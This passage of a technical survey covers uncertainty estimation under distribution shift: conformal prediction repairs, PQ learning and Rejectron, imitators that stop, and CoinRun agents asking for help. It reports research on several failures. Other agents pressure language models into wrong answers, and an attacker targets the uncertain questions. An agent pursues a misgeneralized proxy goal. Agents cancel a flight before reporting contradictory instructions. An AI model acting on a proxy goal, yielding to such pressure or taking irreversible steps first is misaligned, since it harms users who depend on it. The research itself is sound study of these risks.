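In the two-group example, group A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and group B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With 1,000 calibration examples, the 800 from group A count as 200, and the 200 from group B count as 800. The method gives the new input its own weight as a small-sample correction, then sets the threshold at the 90% point of the weighted scores. Since group B's correct labels tend to have higher scores, the threshold rises and the sets grow, so the robot would ask more questions. Coverage might become 98% in group A and 88% in group B, which averages to 90% in the new mix.

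Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones. Theoretical bounds can make the loss look even larger. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where one group becomes about 21 times as common while the rest barely changes. Any bound based on the largest ratio is then as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

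The guarantee requires the rule linking inputs to labels to stay the same and the ratio to be known, though in practice a developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs. *KMM-CP* (2026) states a further assumption, that the new inputs are of kinds that could also occur in the calibration data. Document numbers that never appeared before break this assumption. So does a kitchen where the metal bowl is nearer, if the plastic one was nearer in every calibration scene. Reweighting cannot then reveal that a robot has learned to fetch the nearest bowl, because no calibration scene with the metal bowl nearer exists to be given more weight. Some classifiers abstain on unfamiliar inputs, and a few of these keep a guarantee under any change in the inputs.

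For label shift, the weights are ratios of label frequencies instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method works for any shift that satisfies the same overlap condition, provided the ratio for each combination of input and label is known. But if the rule has changed, knowing that ratio requires knowing how the labels have changed, which is what the user is trying to find out.

Calibrating on each group separately requires no ratio, since 90% coverage in both A and B gives 90% coverage in any mix of the two. The method fails if the relationship between inputs and labels changes within a group.

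### Adjusting after feedback

Adaptive conformal inference, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), changes the error level as results come in. After each prediction it learns the right label and sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target error level, αₜ is the level the method currently uses, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the error level by 0.009, which tends to widen the next set. A hit raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine hits cancel out.

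Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜ₊₁)/(γT)

where the last term in the bracket is the error level after the final update. If the level drops below zero, the method returns every label and cannot miss, so the level rises again. It can therefore never fall below −γ. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the average miss rate over 1,000 predictions is at most 10% plus 1.1 points, whatever kind of shift occurs. This includes concept shift.

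The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many misses may occur just after a sudden change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the method's early theory assumed a fixed reference distribution of scores, even though recent data are more useful under a shift. Newer versions combine several step sizes and give more weight to those that have worked well. But the versions that *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes still update only after the correct label is known.

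An agent may not get that feedback when it most needs it. Like a KWIK learner, the robot gets the right label when it asks, but it may learn nothing when it acts on a wrong singleton. Updating only from its questions would leave out these errors, which matter most. A developer could have people check a random sample of the actions it takes without asking.

On the COVID-19 data, adaptive inference raised coverage by 48 points for shipping conditions, 60 for payment terms and 72 for sales group, but it also made the sets much larger. They contained about 30% of the 45 labels for shipping conditions and between 74% and 89% of the 459 labels for sales group, far too many for a useful question. Lee also retrained the classifiers every quarter. Coverage rose by 19 points for shipping conditions in a single run, but only from zero to 2.2% for sales group.

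### Using the model's own answers as labels

New inputs often arrive long before anyone labels them, so one option is to label them with the classifier's own answers, called pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that this usually sets the threshold too low, because the classifier's top label always has the best conformal score and calibration therefore treats every answer as correct. With the score they use, each set then contains at most one label (barring ties), and coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

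Their improved method keeps the pseudo-label when the classifier is confident and replaces it with a random label when it is not. Random labels tend to have worse scores, which raises the threshold. A labelled set from the original conditions determines how much uncertainty should trigger a random label. The table compares this with three other ways to calibrate, using the noisiest images in their main results and a coverage target of 80%. The figures in brackets are the average numbers of labels per set, out of ten:

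| Labels used for calibration | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for the original images | 23.9% (0.41) | 30.0% (0.83) |
| Pseudo-labels for the noisy images | 33.4% (0.80) | 29.1% (0.79) |
| Pseudo-labels, random when unsure | 52.5% (2.27) | 78.4% (4.84) |
| True labels for the noisy images | 80.3% (5.52) | 80.0% (5.06) |

The method nearly reached the target on CIFAR-10 but missed it by a wide margin on MNIST. Siahkali and colleagues do prove a minimum coverage for pseudo-labels:

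coverage ≥ 1 − α − (classifier's loss on the original data) − (sensitivity × size of the shift)

Sensitivity here is how quickly one label's lead over the others can change as an image changes. The bound assumes that each label is as common as before and that the images within each class have changed only by a limited amount. The random labels raise the bound, but it may still be below the original target.

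Correia and Louizos use unlabelled inputs without assigning them labels. The correct label's score is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores the model gives any label for that input. These limits bound the average loss of coverage across all error levels, and the method reweights the calibration examples to reduce that bound. The limits can be wide when nothing is known about the shift, and Correia and Louizos state that no method can guarantee coverage under every possible new distribution.

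### Why a new rule requires new labels

Suppose users start saying "the usual bowl" and mean the plastic one in some households and the metal one in others. The robot arrives in a new household with its old calibration data and a record of unlabelled requests. Those requests look the same whichever bowl the household means, so any method must produce the same sets in both cases. For 90% coverage in either household, at least 90% of the sets must include the plastic bowl, and at least 90% must include the metal one. At least 80% of the sets must then include both, so the robot would have to ask at least that often.

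None of the repairs can avoid this without new labels. Reweighting by inputs gives the same weights in both households, pseudo-labels repeat the old rule, and adaptive inference has no misses to respond to. The robot could resolve this with one question about what "the usual bowl" means, if it recognises that its old labels may no longer apply.

### When other agents cause the shift

Language-model agents often read one another's answers, which can cause a shift even if the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same kind of questions with an invented conversation in which six turns from other agents all supported one wrong answer.

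Set coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The right answer dropped out of the set for 19.8% of the questions and entered it for 3.2%. When the other agents disagreed among themselves or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. The models were small and dated from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

An attacker could do more damage by choosing which questions to target, and would not need to know the right answers to do this. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor and applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

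Hu and Su also tested the rule of acting on singletons and otherwise passing the question to a person. They applied pressure to all the questions. Among the cases where this changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the set was a wrong singleton 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the corresponding figure was 71%. Under pressure, the combined predictor acted alone on 9% of all questions, down from 45%.

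This shift does not fit neatly into the earlier table. If the input is only the question, the inputs and right answers stay the same and only the model's scores change. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so reweighting does nothing. Counting the conversation as part of the input would make this a covariate shift, but an attacker can keep changing the conversation, so there is no fixed distribution from which to calculate a ratio. The problem also affects rules based on agreement. The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* answered independently, but agents that read one another's answers may agree because one of them persuaded the rest.

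Calibrating on questions answered under pressure brought coverage back to 90%, but it required labelled examples of the attack. The average set also grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the combined predictor acted alone on only 3.6% of questions. Hu and Su recommend that before deploying a model, developers test how often it changes its answer under pressure, and that agents exposed to such pressure should not act on singletons without a person's approval.

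## Classifiers and imitators that abstain under arbitrary shift

Reweighting fails on inputs unlike any in the calibration data, and adaptive conformal inference needs the correct label after each prediction. A classifier that may abstain can keep its errors rare without either method, however far the inputs shift, as long as it can decline as many new inputs as necessary and the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

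### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for general families of classifiers. They call the task PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs on which h may answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, these must satisfy

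P(reject an input from P) + P(answer an input from Q wrongly) ≤ ε

Q can be any distribution at all. A related version of the guarantee covers test inputs that an adversary picks after inspecting h.

The definition limits rejections on P because no method could limit them on Q. If every new input is unlike the training data, the learner may have to reject them all. The limit on P only rules out a learner that also rejects familiar inputs.

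The error term is a share of all test inputs, so it can be much lower than the selective risk. If 2% of test inputs get a wrong answer and the answer rate is 10%, the selective risk is 20%.

The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because almost any learned classifier makes some mistakes. If the classifier and its abstention rule are fixed in advance, an adversary who finds one input that is misclassified without abstention can send it repeatedly. A learner that sees the test inputs first can notice the suspicious cluster of repeated inputs.

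A learner may need to see the test inputs even when the family of possible rules is very simple. Suppose the right rule labels one interval of the number line positive and everything else negative, and all the training examples are negative. A small positive interval could lie in any gap between them, so a learner that answers only when every rule consistent with the training examples agrees can't answer on any new input. A learner that also sees the test inputs can abstain in any gap that contains more than k of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. The positive interval fits inside one gap, so this learner makes at most k errors.

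### Rejectron

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, looks for rival classifiers that the training data cannot rule out:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled examples.
2. Find a rival c in the same family that matches h on every training example but differs from it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c differs from h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject all inputs on which the two differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.
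4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer whatever remains.

Suppose a robot should lift light boxes with one arm and heavy ones with two, and "heavy" means at or above some unknown weight. In training, boxes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg were light, and boxes of 8 and 9 kg were heavy. The threshold could be anywhere above 4 kg and up to 8 kg, and h puts it at 6 kg. Ten test boxes weigh 2, 3, 5, 5.2, 5.5, 5.8, 6.5, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg. With ε = 0.2, Rejectron runs for two rounds:

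| Round | Rival's threshold | Accepted test boxes on which it differs from h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 kg | 5, 5.2, 5.5 and 5.8 kg (40%) | Reject weights from 4.5 kg up to 6 kg |
| 2 | 8 kg | 6.5 kg (10%) | Stop |

If the true threshold is 5 kg, h would have been wrong about four boxes, and the robot now asks about all four. If it is 7 kg, the robot wrongly uses two arms for the 6.5 kg box, an error rate of 10%. A unanimity rule would also have declined that box and made no errors. If the batch had included two more 6.5 kg boxes, the second rival would have differed from h on 3 of 12 boxes, or 25%, and Rejectron would have rejected that range too.

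Unanimity works well for thresholds because it rejects only the inputs in one gap. For richer families, Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that unanimity can reject every test input even when P and Q are the same.

The proof that errors are rare assumes that the true rule is in the family. The true rule matches h on all the training examples, so it is one of the possible rivals. If h accepted and misclassified more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and Rejectron could not have stopped.

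Rejections on P are rare because the rejected region is simple and contains no training example. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of classifiers defines the whole region. If a region this simple had high probability under P, at least one of the n training examples would probably have landed in it.

Ordinary training can carry out the search in step 2. The developer copies each training example n + 1 times with h's label, adds each accepted test input once with the opposite label, and fits a classifier to the result. Disagreeing with h on one training example then adds more training error than agreeing with h on every accepted test input.

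Rejectron can also catch a proxy goal, such as fetching the nearest bowl when the user wants one that is safe to heat. Suppose the robot's rule and the intended rule agree on all the training scenes, but the metal bowl is often nearer in the new kitchens. The rules would then disagree in those scenes, and the robot would ask. But both rules must be in the family, and the scenes where they disagree must make up more than a share ε of the test inputs. With ε = 5%, Rejectron could miss a conflict that arises in 1% of kitchens, even if the mistake would start a fire.

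### How much data it takes

The guarantee depends on the complexity of the family, measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε\* of P and errs on at most 2ε\* of Q, where

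ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this allows 9.4% rejections and 18.7% errors. With a million examples, the figures fall to 1.1% and 2.2%.

Up to logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like √(d/n), whereas the error of ordinary learning without shift shrinks like d/n. No algorithm can avoid the slower rate in general. Suppose P is uniform over 6,400 inputs and Q is uniform over 80 of them, one of which is positive. A training set of 800 examples will miss about 70 of the 80. Rejecting those 70 rejects 1.1% of P. Answering "negative" on all 70 will probably misclassify the positive one, which makes up 1.25% of Q. More unlabelled inputs would not help, because they contain no information about which input is positive.

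Kalai and Kanade avoid this limit by charging a fixed price c for each abstention, as in Chow's rule, instead of capping rejections on P. Their method chooses when to abstain so as to minimise the worst total loss that any classifier consistent with the training data could imply. The average loss is then at most

c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.2, d = 1 and n = 10,000, the limit is 2% + 0.3% = 2.3%. It applies to the average over samples. Kalai and Kanade show that a limit that held for nearly every sample would have to be looser.

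### The price of the guarantee

The share of the test distribution Q that Rejectron rejects is at most the share of the training distribution P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If P and Q don't overlap, the distance is 1, so Rejectron may reject every input from Q. The bound can also be much higher than the share that needs to be rejected. Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 equally common mushroom species and then used on ten equally common species, nine of which were in its training data. The distance is 0.91, but a classifier that rejected only the new species would reject just 10% of the inputs.

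The same rule must also determine the correct labels in both the training and test distributions. If "the usual bowl" changes its meaning, the true rule for the new scenes may contradict the training labels, in which case Rejectron doesn't compare its classifier against that rule. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a change to the law that defines which images are illegal.

Noise weakens the result considerably. If the best rule in the family is wrong on up to 2% of each distribution, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections add up to less than 5%. Rejectron guarantees only that errors stay within 44% and rejections within 80%, even with unlimited data.

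Searching for rivals can also take too long to be practical. Finding the best-fitting classifier is computationally hard even for rules of the form "any of these conditions holds". With no assumptions about P, PQ learning is as hard as some problems widely believed to be intractable.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem tractable for several families of classifiers by assuming that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose squared value is much higher on average for the test inputs than for the training inputs. Nearly all the test inputs where that value is extreme must be outliers, so the algorithm can reject that region and lose few familiar inputs. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. For linear classifiers at a fixed accuracy,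 the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

The same technique improves a cruder approach, in which the learner rejects the whole test set if it detects a shift. Earlier algorithms of this type could reject everything because of a tiny shift, while the 2024 version tolerates a moderate one.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended fast algorithms to more families of classifiers. Its filter examines the inputs that the learned classifier labels positive separately from those it labels negative, and rejects regions where test inputs are overrepresented by more than a set factor. Requiring a closer match, such as equal averages, would be too strict. If training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the averages differ although no test input is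 unfamiliar.

The new filter is much faster for rules such as "A and B, or C and D". The exponent in its running time grows with the square of the logarithm of the rule's length, whereas the previous best exponent grew roughly with the square root of the length.

Imperfect rules remain costly. Let η be the share of P that the learner may reject. The guaranteed limit on errors is

best rule's test error + (best rule's training error + lowest training error in the family) / η + ε

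where the "best rule" is the one with the lowest combined error on both distributions. If all three errors are 1% and η is 10%, the limit is 21% plus ε. Doubling η to 20% lowers it to 11% plus ε.

### Tests on letters and small batches

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified method on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lowercase letters and a second model to tell test images from training images. They then rejected the images the second model marked as coming from the test set. In one test, half the images were capitals. In another, half were copies of a few images the classifier had misclassified, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both tests while rejecting few ordinary letters.

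SelectiveNet, whose abstention rule is set without using the test inputs, had an error rate of only 0.8% on the capitals but a reported 76.8% on the near-copies. The second figure probably covers only the adversarial half of the images, because the other half were ordinary letters that SelectiveNet rarely got wrong. It still shows how badly a fixed abstention rule can fail when the same mistakes recur.

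Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list practical obstacles to using Rejectron. It handles only two labels, its copied data set grows with the square of the number of examples, and nothing stops the rival classifiers from overfitting. Their adaptation, the Detectron, trains one set of rivals to disagree with the deployed model on new inputs and another to disagree with it on unused inputs from the original source. If the rivals disagree with the model much more often on the new inputs, the shift is probably harmful. The Detectron works with neural networks and boosted trees, and it outperformed earlier detectors, especially when given as few as ten new inputs. It warns about the batch as a whole, so a person would still have to decide what the model should do next.

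### Imitators that know when to stop

A robot that acts over many steps can end up in unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to a robot that imitates an expert. The robot has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations in the test environment. For example, a self-driving car might learn from fully instrumented cars in one city and from dashcam footage without steering commands in another.

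The learner returns a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The policy must rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, it must perform nearly as well until it stops as the expert would have over the same stretch.

Applying Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, certifies a whole stretch of steps at once. It picks a base policy and a small set of other policies, called validators, that all match every demonstration. The robot follows the base policy until any validator would take a different action, then stops.

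The danger is that the base policy departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. A small committee of validators is enough to limit this risk. If we draw 20 policies at random from one source and run the base policy along a recorded journey, each of the 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being strictly the first to disagree with it. So if 19 of them serve as validators, the remaining one will disagree before all of them at most 5% of the time. An argument from game theory then shows that some way of drawing validators works against every policy consistent with the demonstrations, including the expert's. The size of the committee doesn't depend on the length of the journey or the number of candidate policies.

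For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, both the stopping rate in training and the excess cost in the test environment shrink at the rate √(ln|Π|/n). Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recorded journeys from each environment, and excess cost is measured as a fraction of the highest possible cost of a journey. Journey length affects this rate only through |Π|, which can grow with length if the policy uses different rules at different steps.

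The constants are large. With 1,000 candidate policies, 100,000 journeys from each environment and 95% confidence, one choice of settings limits the stopping rate to 2.0% and the excess cost to about 17% of the maximum.

When an expert chooses actions partly at random, small differences between policies are normal, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences along the journey and stops when the total exceeds a budget θ. The guarantees are then weaker and require more data. Other versions handle an expert whose behaviour no candidate policy matches exactly, and recordings from different experts.

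Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander. The learner received 30 labelled landings without wind and 30 unlabelled ones with a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. With three validators and θ = 2, it rarely handed over control in calm conditions but did so reliably in the wind. Over 20 trials, raising θ made handovers rarer and moved performance in the wind towards that of an imitator that never hands over control. The validators came from a greedy heuristic, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

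The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. A household robot would have no data for comparing its candidate policies in a home where nobody has recorded an expert.

### When stopping is unsafe

The basic guarantee does not cover what happens after the robot stops. If a lander switched itself off 50 metres above the ground, the crash would not count against it. Goel and colleagues describe a car trained on dry roads that recognises a blizzard and pulls over, but the car has never practised pulling over on ice.

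They therefore also analyse a stricter measure, which has the expert take control when the learner stops and counts the cost of the whole journey. This penalises a learner that hands over a car already sliding towards a wall. If the validators trigger the stop no later than the base policy's first departure from a deterministic expert, the expert takes over in a situation that its own driving could have produced. The remaining risk comes from journeys where the validators trigger the stop too late.

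This measure assumes that the expert is available immediately and continues as if there had been no interruption. A driver who has been reading for an hour may need several seconds to take over. In the lander experiment, the expert was a controller tuned to land in the wind, so a handover nearly always helped.

Software agents can also stop at a bad moment. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, some models cancelled a flight before reporting that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory, which left the user worse off than if the models had never started. SeqRejectron would not necessarily prevent this, because it compares the policies only on the current step. If all the validators agree on cancelling the flight and disagree only about the rebooking, the agent stops after the cancellation.

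## CoinRun, an agent that asks for help while pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that has learned a proxy goal may show no sign of trouble, because it can do the wrong thing confidently and skilfully. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for systems that catch this beforehand. Such a system would detect when several rules fit its training data but disagree elsewhere, leaving a concept underdetermined, and would then ask a person about the cases where the rules disagree. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification.

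They illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

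The effect is real, whether or not the army ever built this network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes classifiers trained on images in which a simple feature, such as the brightness of the background, usually matched the label. The classifiers relied almost entirely on that feature, so they were nearly perfect on images where it matched the label and failed almost completely on the rare images where it didn't.

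Taylor and colleagues considered two of the methods already described, KWIK learning and conformal prediction. A KWIK learner would ask about a bright picture of an American tank, but only if its list of hypotheses included both one about tank type and one about brightness. A conformal predictor must usually return several labels for ambiguous pictures, or it would miss the right label too often. They judged conformal prediction insufficient because it depends on exchangeability and because a single error among the permitted 5% could be disastrous.

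### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by trial and error on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so the same moves worked for both "reach the coin" and "go right". When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

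This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. Such an agent can use its skills to do harm, whereas one that had lost them would probably run into a monster.

Further tests helped identify the proxy goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was not aiming for the wall. They also examined the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

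An agent pursuing the wrong goal can still collect many coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5% for a policy that chose at random among moves to the right.

### When the agent asks

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained a "weak" agent with the coin at the far right and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. They then put the weak agent in levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, it could either choose an action itself or ask the expert to choose. They compared methods that asked equally often, rather than penalizing each request.

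They ran each test on 1,000 environment seeds, which vary the levels. But they describe only one weak agent, so the results do not show how much another training run might differ.

They tried five measures of the weak agent's confidence:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the raw score behind that probability
- the probability of the action it actually picked
- the raw score of that action
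- the entropy of its choice, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly

Each threshold was a percentile of the confidence values recorded on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its confidence was below the 20th percentile. After the coin was moved, the request rates stayed very close to the chosen percentiles, which suggests that the agent's overall confidence hardly changed. If it had fallen, the agent would have asked in more than 20% of steps at the 20th-percentile threshold.

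With all five measures, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and the measures did not differ significantly. But most requests came at the far wall, after the agent had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, where advice would have been most useful.

Trinh and colleagues then tried two anomaly detectors based on Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to place familiar observations close together and scores a new observation by its distance from their centre. One detector used the raw game image, and the other used the weak agent's internal features from the second-last layer of its network. The internal-feature detector did clearly better than the confidence measures, while the raw-image detector barely beat them. The coin takes up very few pixels, so a change in its position may be hard to detect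 among changes in the background, the ground and the monsters.

Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked significantly better than all five confidence measures and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin. With the better anomaly detector, the agent also asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin. The experiment shows that the expert's help is useful, but gives little evidence that the agent could detect when it needed help.

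### Why the agent did not ask about the coin

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels. At each step, a helper chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. This would rarely be possible in practice, since it requires access to the new conditions in advance. Both helpers did far better than every other method, including random asking, but they chose different moments to ask:

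| What the helper could observe | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that used the image asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, while the one that used the internal features asked near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy even without information about the coin.

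Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal features do not represent the coin. In training, the agent could get every reward by going right, so it did not need to represent the coin separately. If they are right, no test that relies only on those features could detect that the coin is in the wrong place.

This explanation fits the critic's lack of response to the coin, but the evidence is indirect. The helper might not have used a weak signal about the coin because ledges were a more useful guide. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to locate the coin from the internal features alone.

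An earlier study also suggests that training can remove useful signs of uncertainty. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) tests whether the entropy of a CoinRun agent's choices can identify unfamiliar levels. After a single training update, entropy ranked an unfamiliar observation above a familiar one about 71–78% of the time. By the end of training, it mostly did worse than the other detectors in the study.

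### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a relocated coin. The closest is *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including other video games, grid mazes and a simulated robot arm. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three.

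Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, so the anomaly detector's advantage in the 2024 experiment may not be typical. But among helpers trained on the test conditions, those that could use the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those limited to the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This supports the idea that an agent trained to act alone does not learn what it needs to decide when to ask. However, this study's version of CoinRun used harder levels for testing than for training and did not deliberately move the coin, so it mainly tests whether an agent can ask for help when its skills fall short.

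Language-model agents also miss gaps in what they have been told. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could recover these facts only by asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to decide for itself when to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% and asked about only 14% of the gaps.

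In one common pattern, the models resembled the CoinRun agent because they formed confident false beliefs and did not notice that they lacked information, although these failures did not necessarily involve a wrong goal. With training, a model with 32 billion parameters learned to ask better questions and solve more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. However, its reward depended on a list of the missing facts, so the developers had to know what information was missing.

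### Calibrating a confident proxy

Conformal calibration may not correct for the agent's misplaced confidence, even though the threshold depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a developer has 999 calibration cases labeled with the correct action, and "go right" and "reach the coin" require different actions in only 10 of them. The model always gives the action for "go right", the proxy goal, a probability of 0.99, and in those 10 cases it gives the intended action 0.01.

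As before, the conformal score is 1 minus the probability of the correct action. That gives 989 scores of 0.01 and 10 scores of 0.99. With an error level of 5%, the threshold is the score at rank

⌈(999 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 950

which is 0.01. The prediction set therefore contains only actions with a probability of at least 0.99. Every set is a singleton containing the proxy goal's action, and set coverage is about 99%, well above the 95% target.

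Now suppose that the goals differ in 90% of cases after deployment. Set coverage falls to 10%. Because every set is still a singleton, the agent never asks for help, and it is wrong 90% of the time. The share of cases where the goals differ has risen by 89 percentage points, and coverage has fallen by the same amount, the largest drop that the total variation bound allows.

More calibration cases of this kind would not produce well-timed questions either:

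| Calibration cases where the goals differ (out of 999) | Threshold | Actions in each set | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | Proxy goal's action only | Never asks |
| 49 | 0.01 | Proxy goal's action only | Never asks |
| 50 | 0.99 | All with a probability of at least 0.01 | Always asks |

The model's probabilities are the same whether or not the goals differ, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of case. Lowering the error level has the same effect as adding more cases. With 10 such cases and an error level of 1%, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the agent asks every time. A selective classifier would have the same problem because its confidence is always 0.99.

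Calibrating separately on the cases where the coin is away from the right-hand wall would work. With only 10 examples in that group, the procedure cannot exclude any action at the 5% level, so the agent would always ask in those cases. In the other group, the threshold would stay at 0.01 and the agent would act. But the developer would have to know that the coin's position matters and be able to detect it.

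*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) proposes a less demanding way to divide the cases. It shows that the rate of misses varies with the classifier's confidence and with how much the classifier differs from the best possible one. The proposed method estimates this difference with a "trust score" and aims for the right coverage at each combination of confidence and trust. In tests on images, it generally improved coverage for subgroups. In CoinRun, however, a trust score computed from features that ignore the coin would probably be no more useful than the agent's confidence.

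Abstaining more often can even lower accuracy on the kinds of cases a proxy gets wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that more abstention raised average accuracy but sometimes lowered it for particular groups, especially when the data contained misleading correlations. Abstention helped all the groups when the models were trained to be about equally accurate on each one, which suggests dealing with the proxy during training.

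### Adding levels that separate the goals

The simplest change is to move the coin in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that mild variation in the coin's position was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal.

Other tasks may need more variation. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within one corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

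The timing of the extra levels may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and then tested which of two objects they went to in new mazes. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. If the targets in both stages shared a feature, the agent developed a stronger preference for that feature and a much weaker one for the new target's other feature. For example, an agent trained to find red crosses and then red rings would have a weaker preference for the ring shape than if its first target had not been red. An agent that has already learned to go right might likewise learn little about the coin from extra levels in which going right still often works.

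Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It might help developers decide which proxy goals to test for, but so far it covers only small mazes. To add the right levels, a developer has to suspect the proxy goal and know which action is correct when the proxy conflicts with the intended goal.

### Training for worst-case regret

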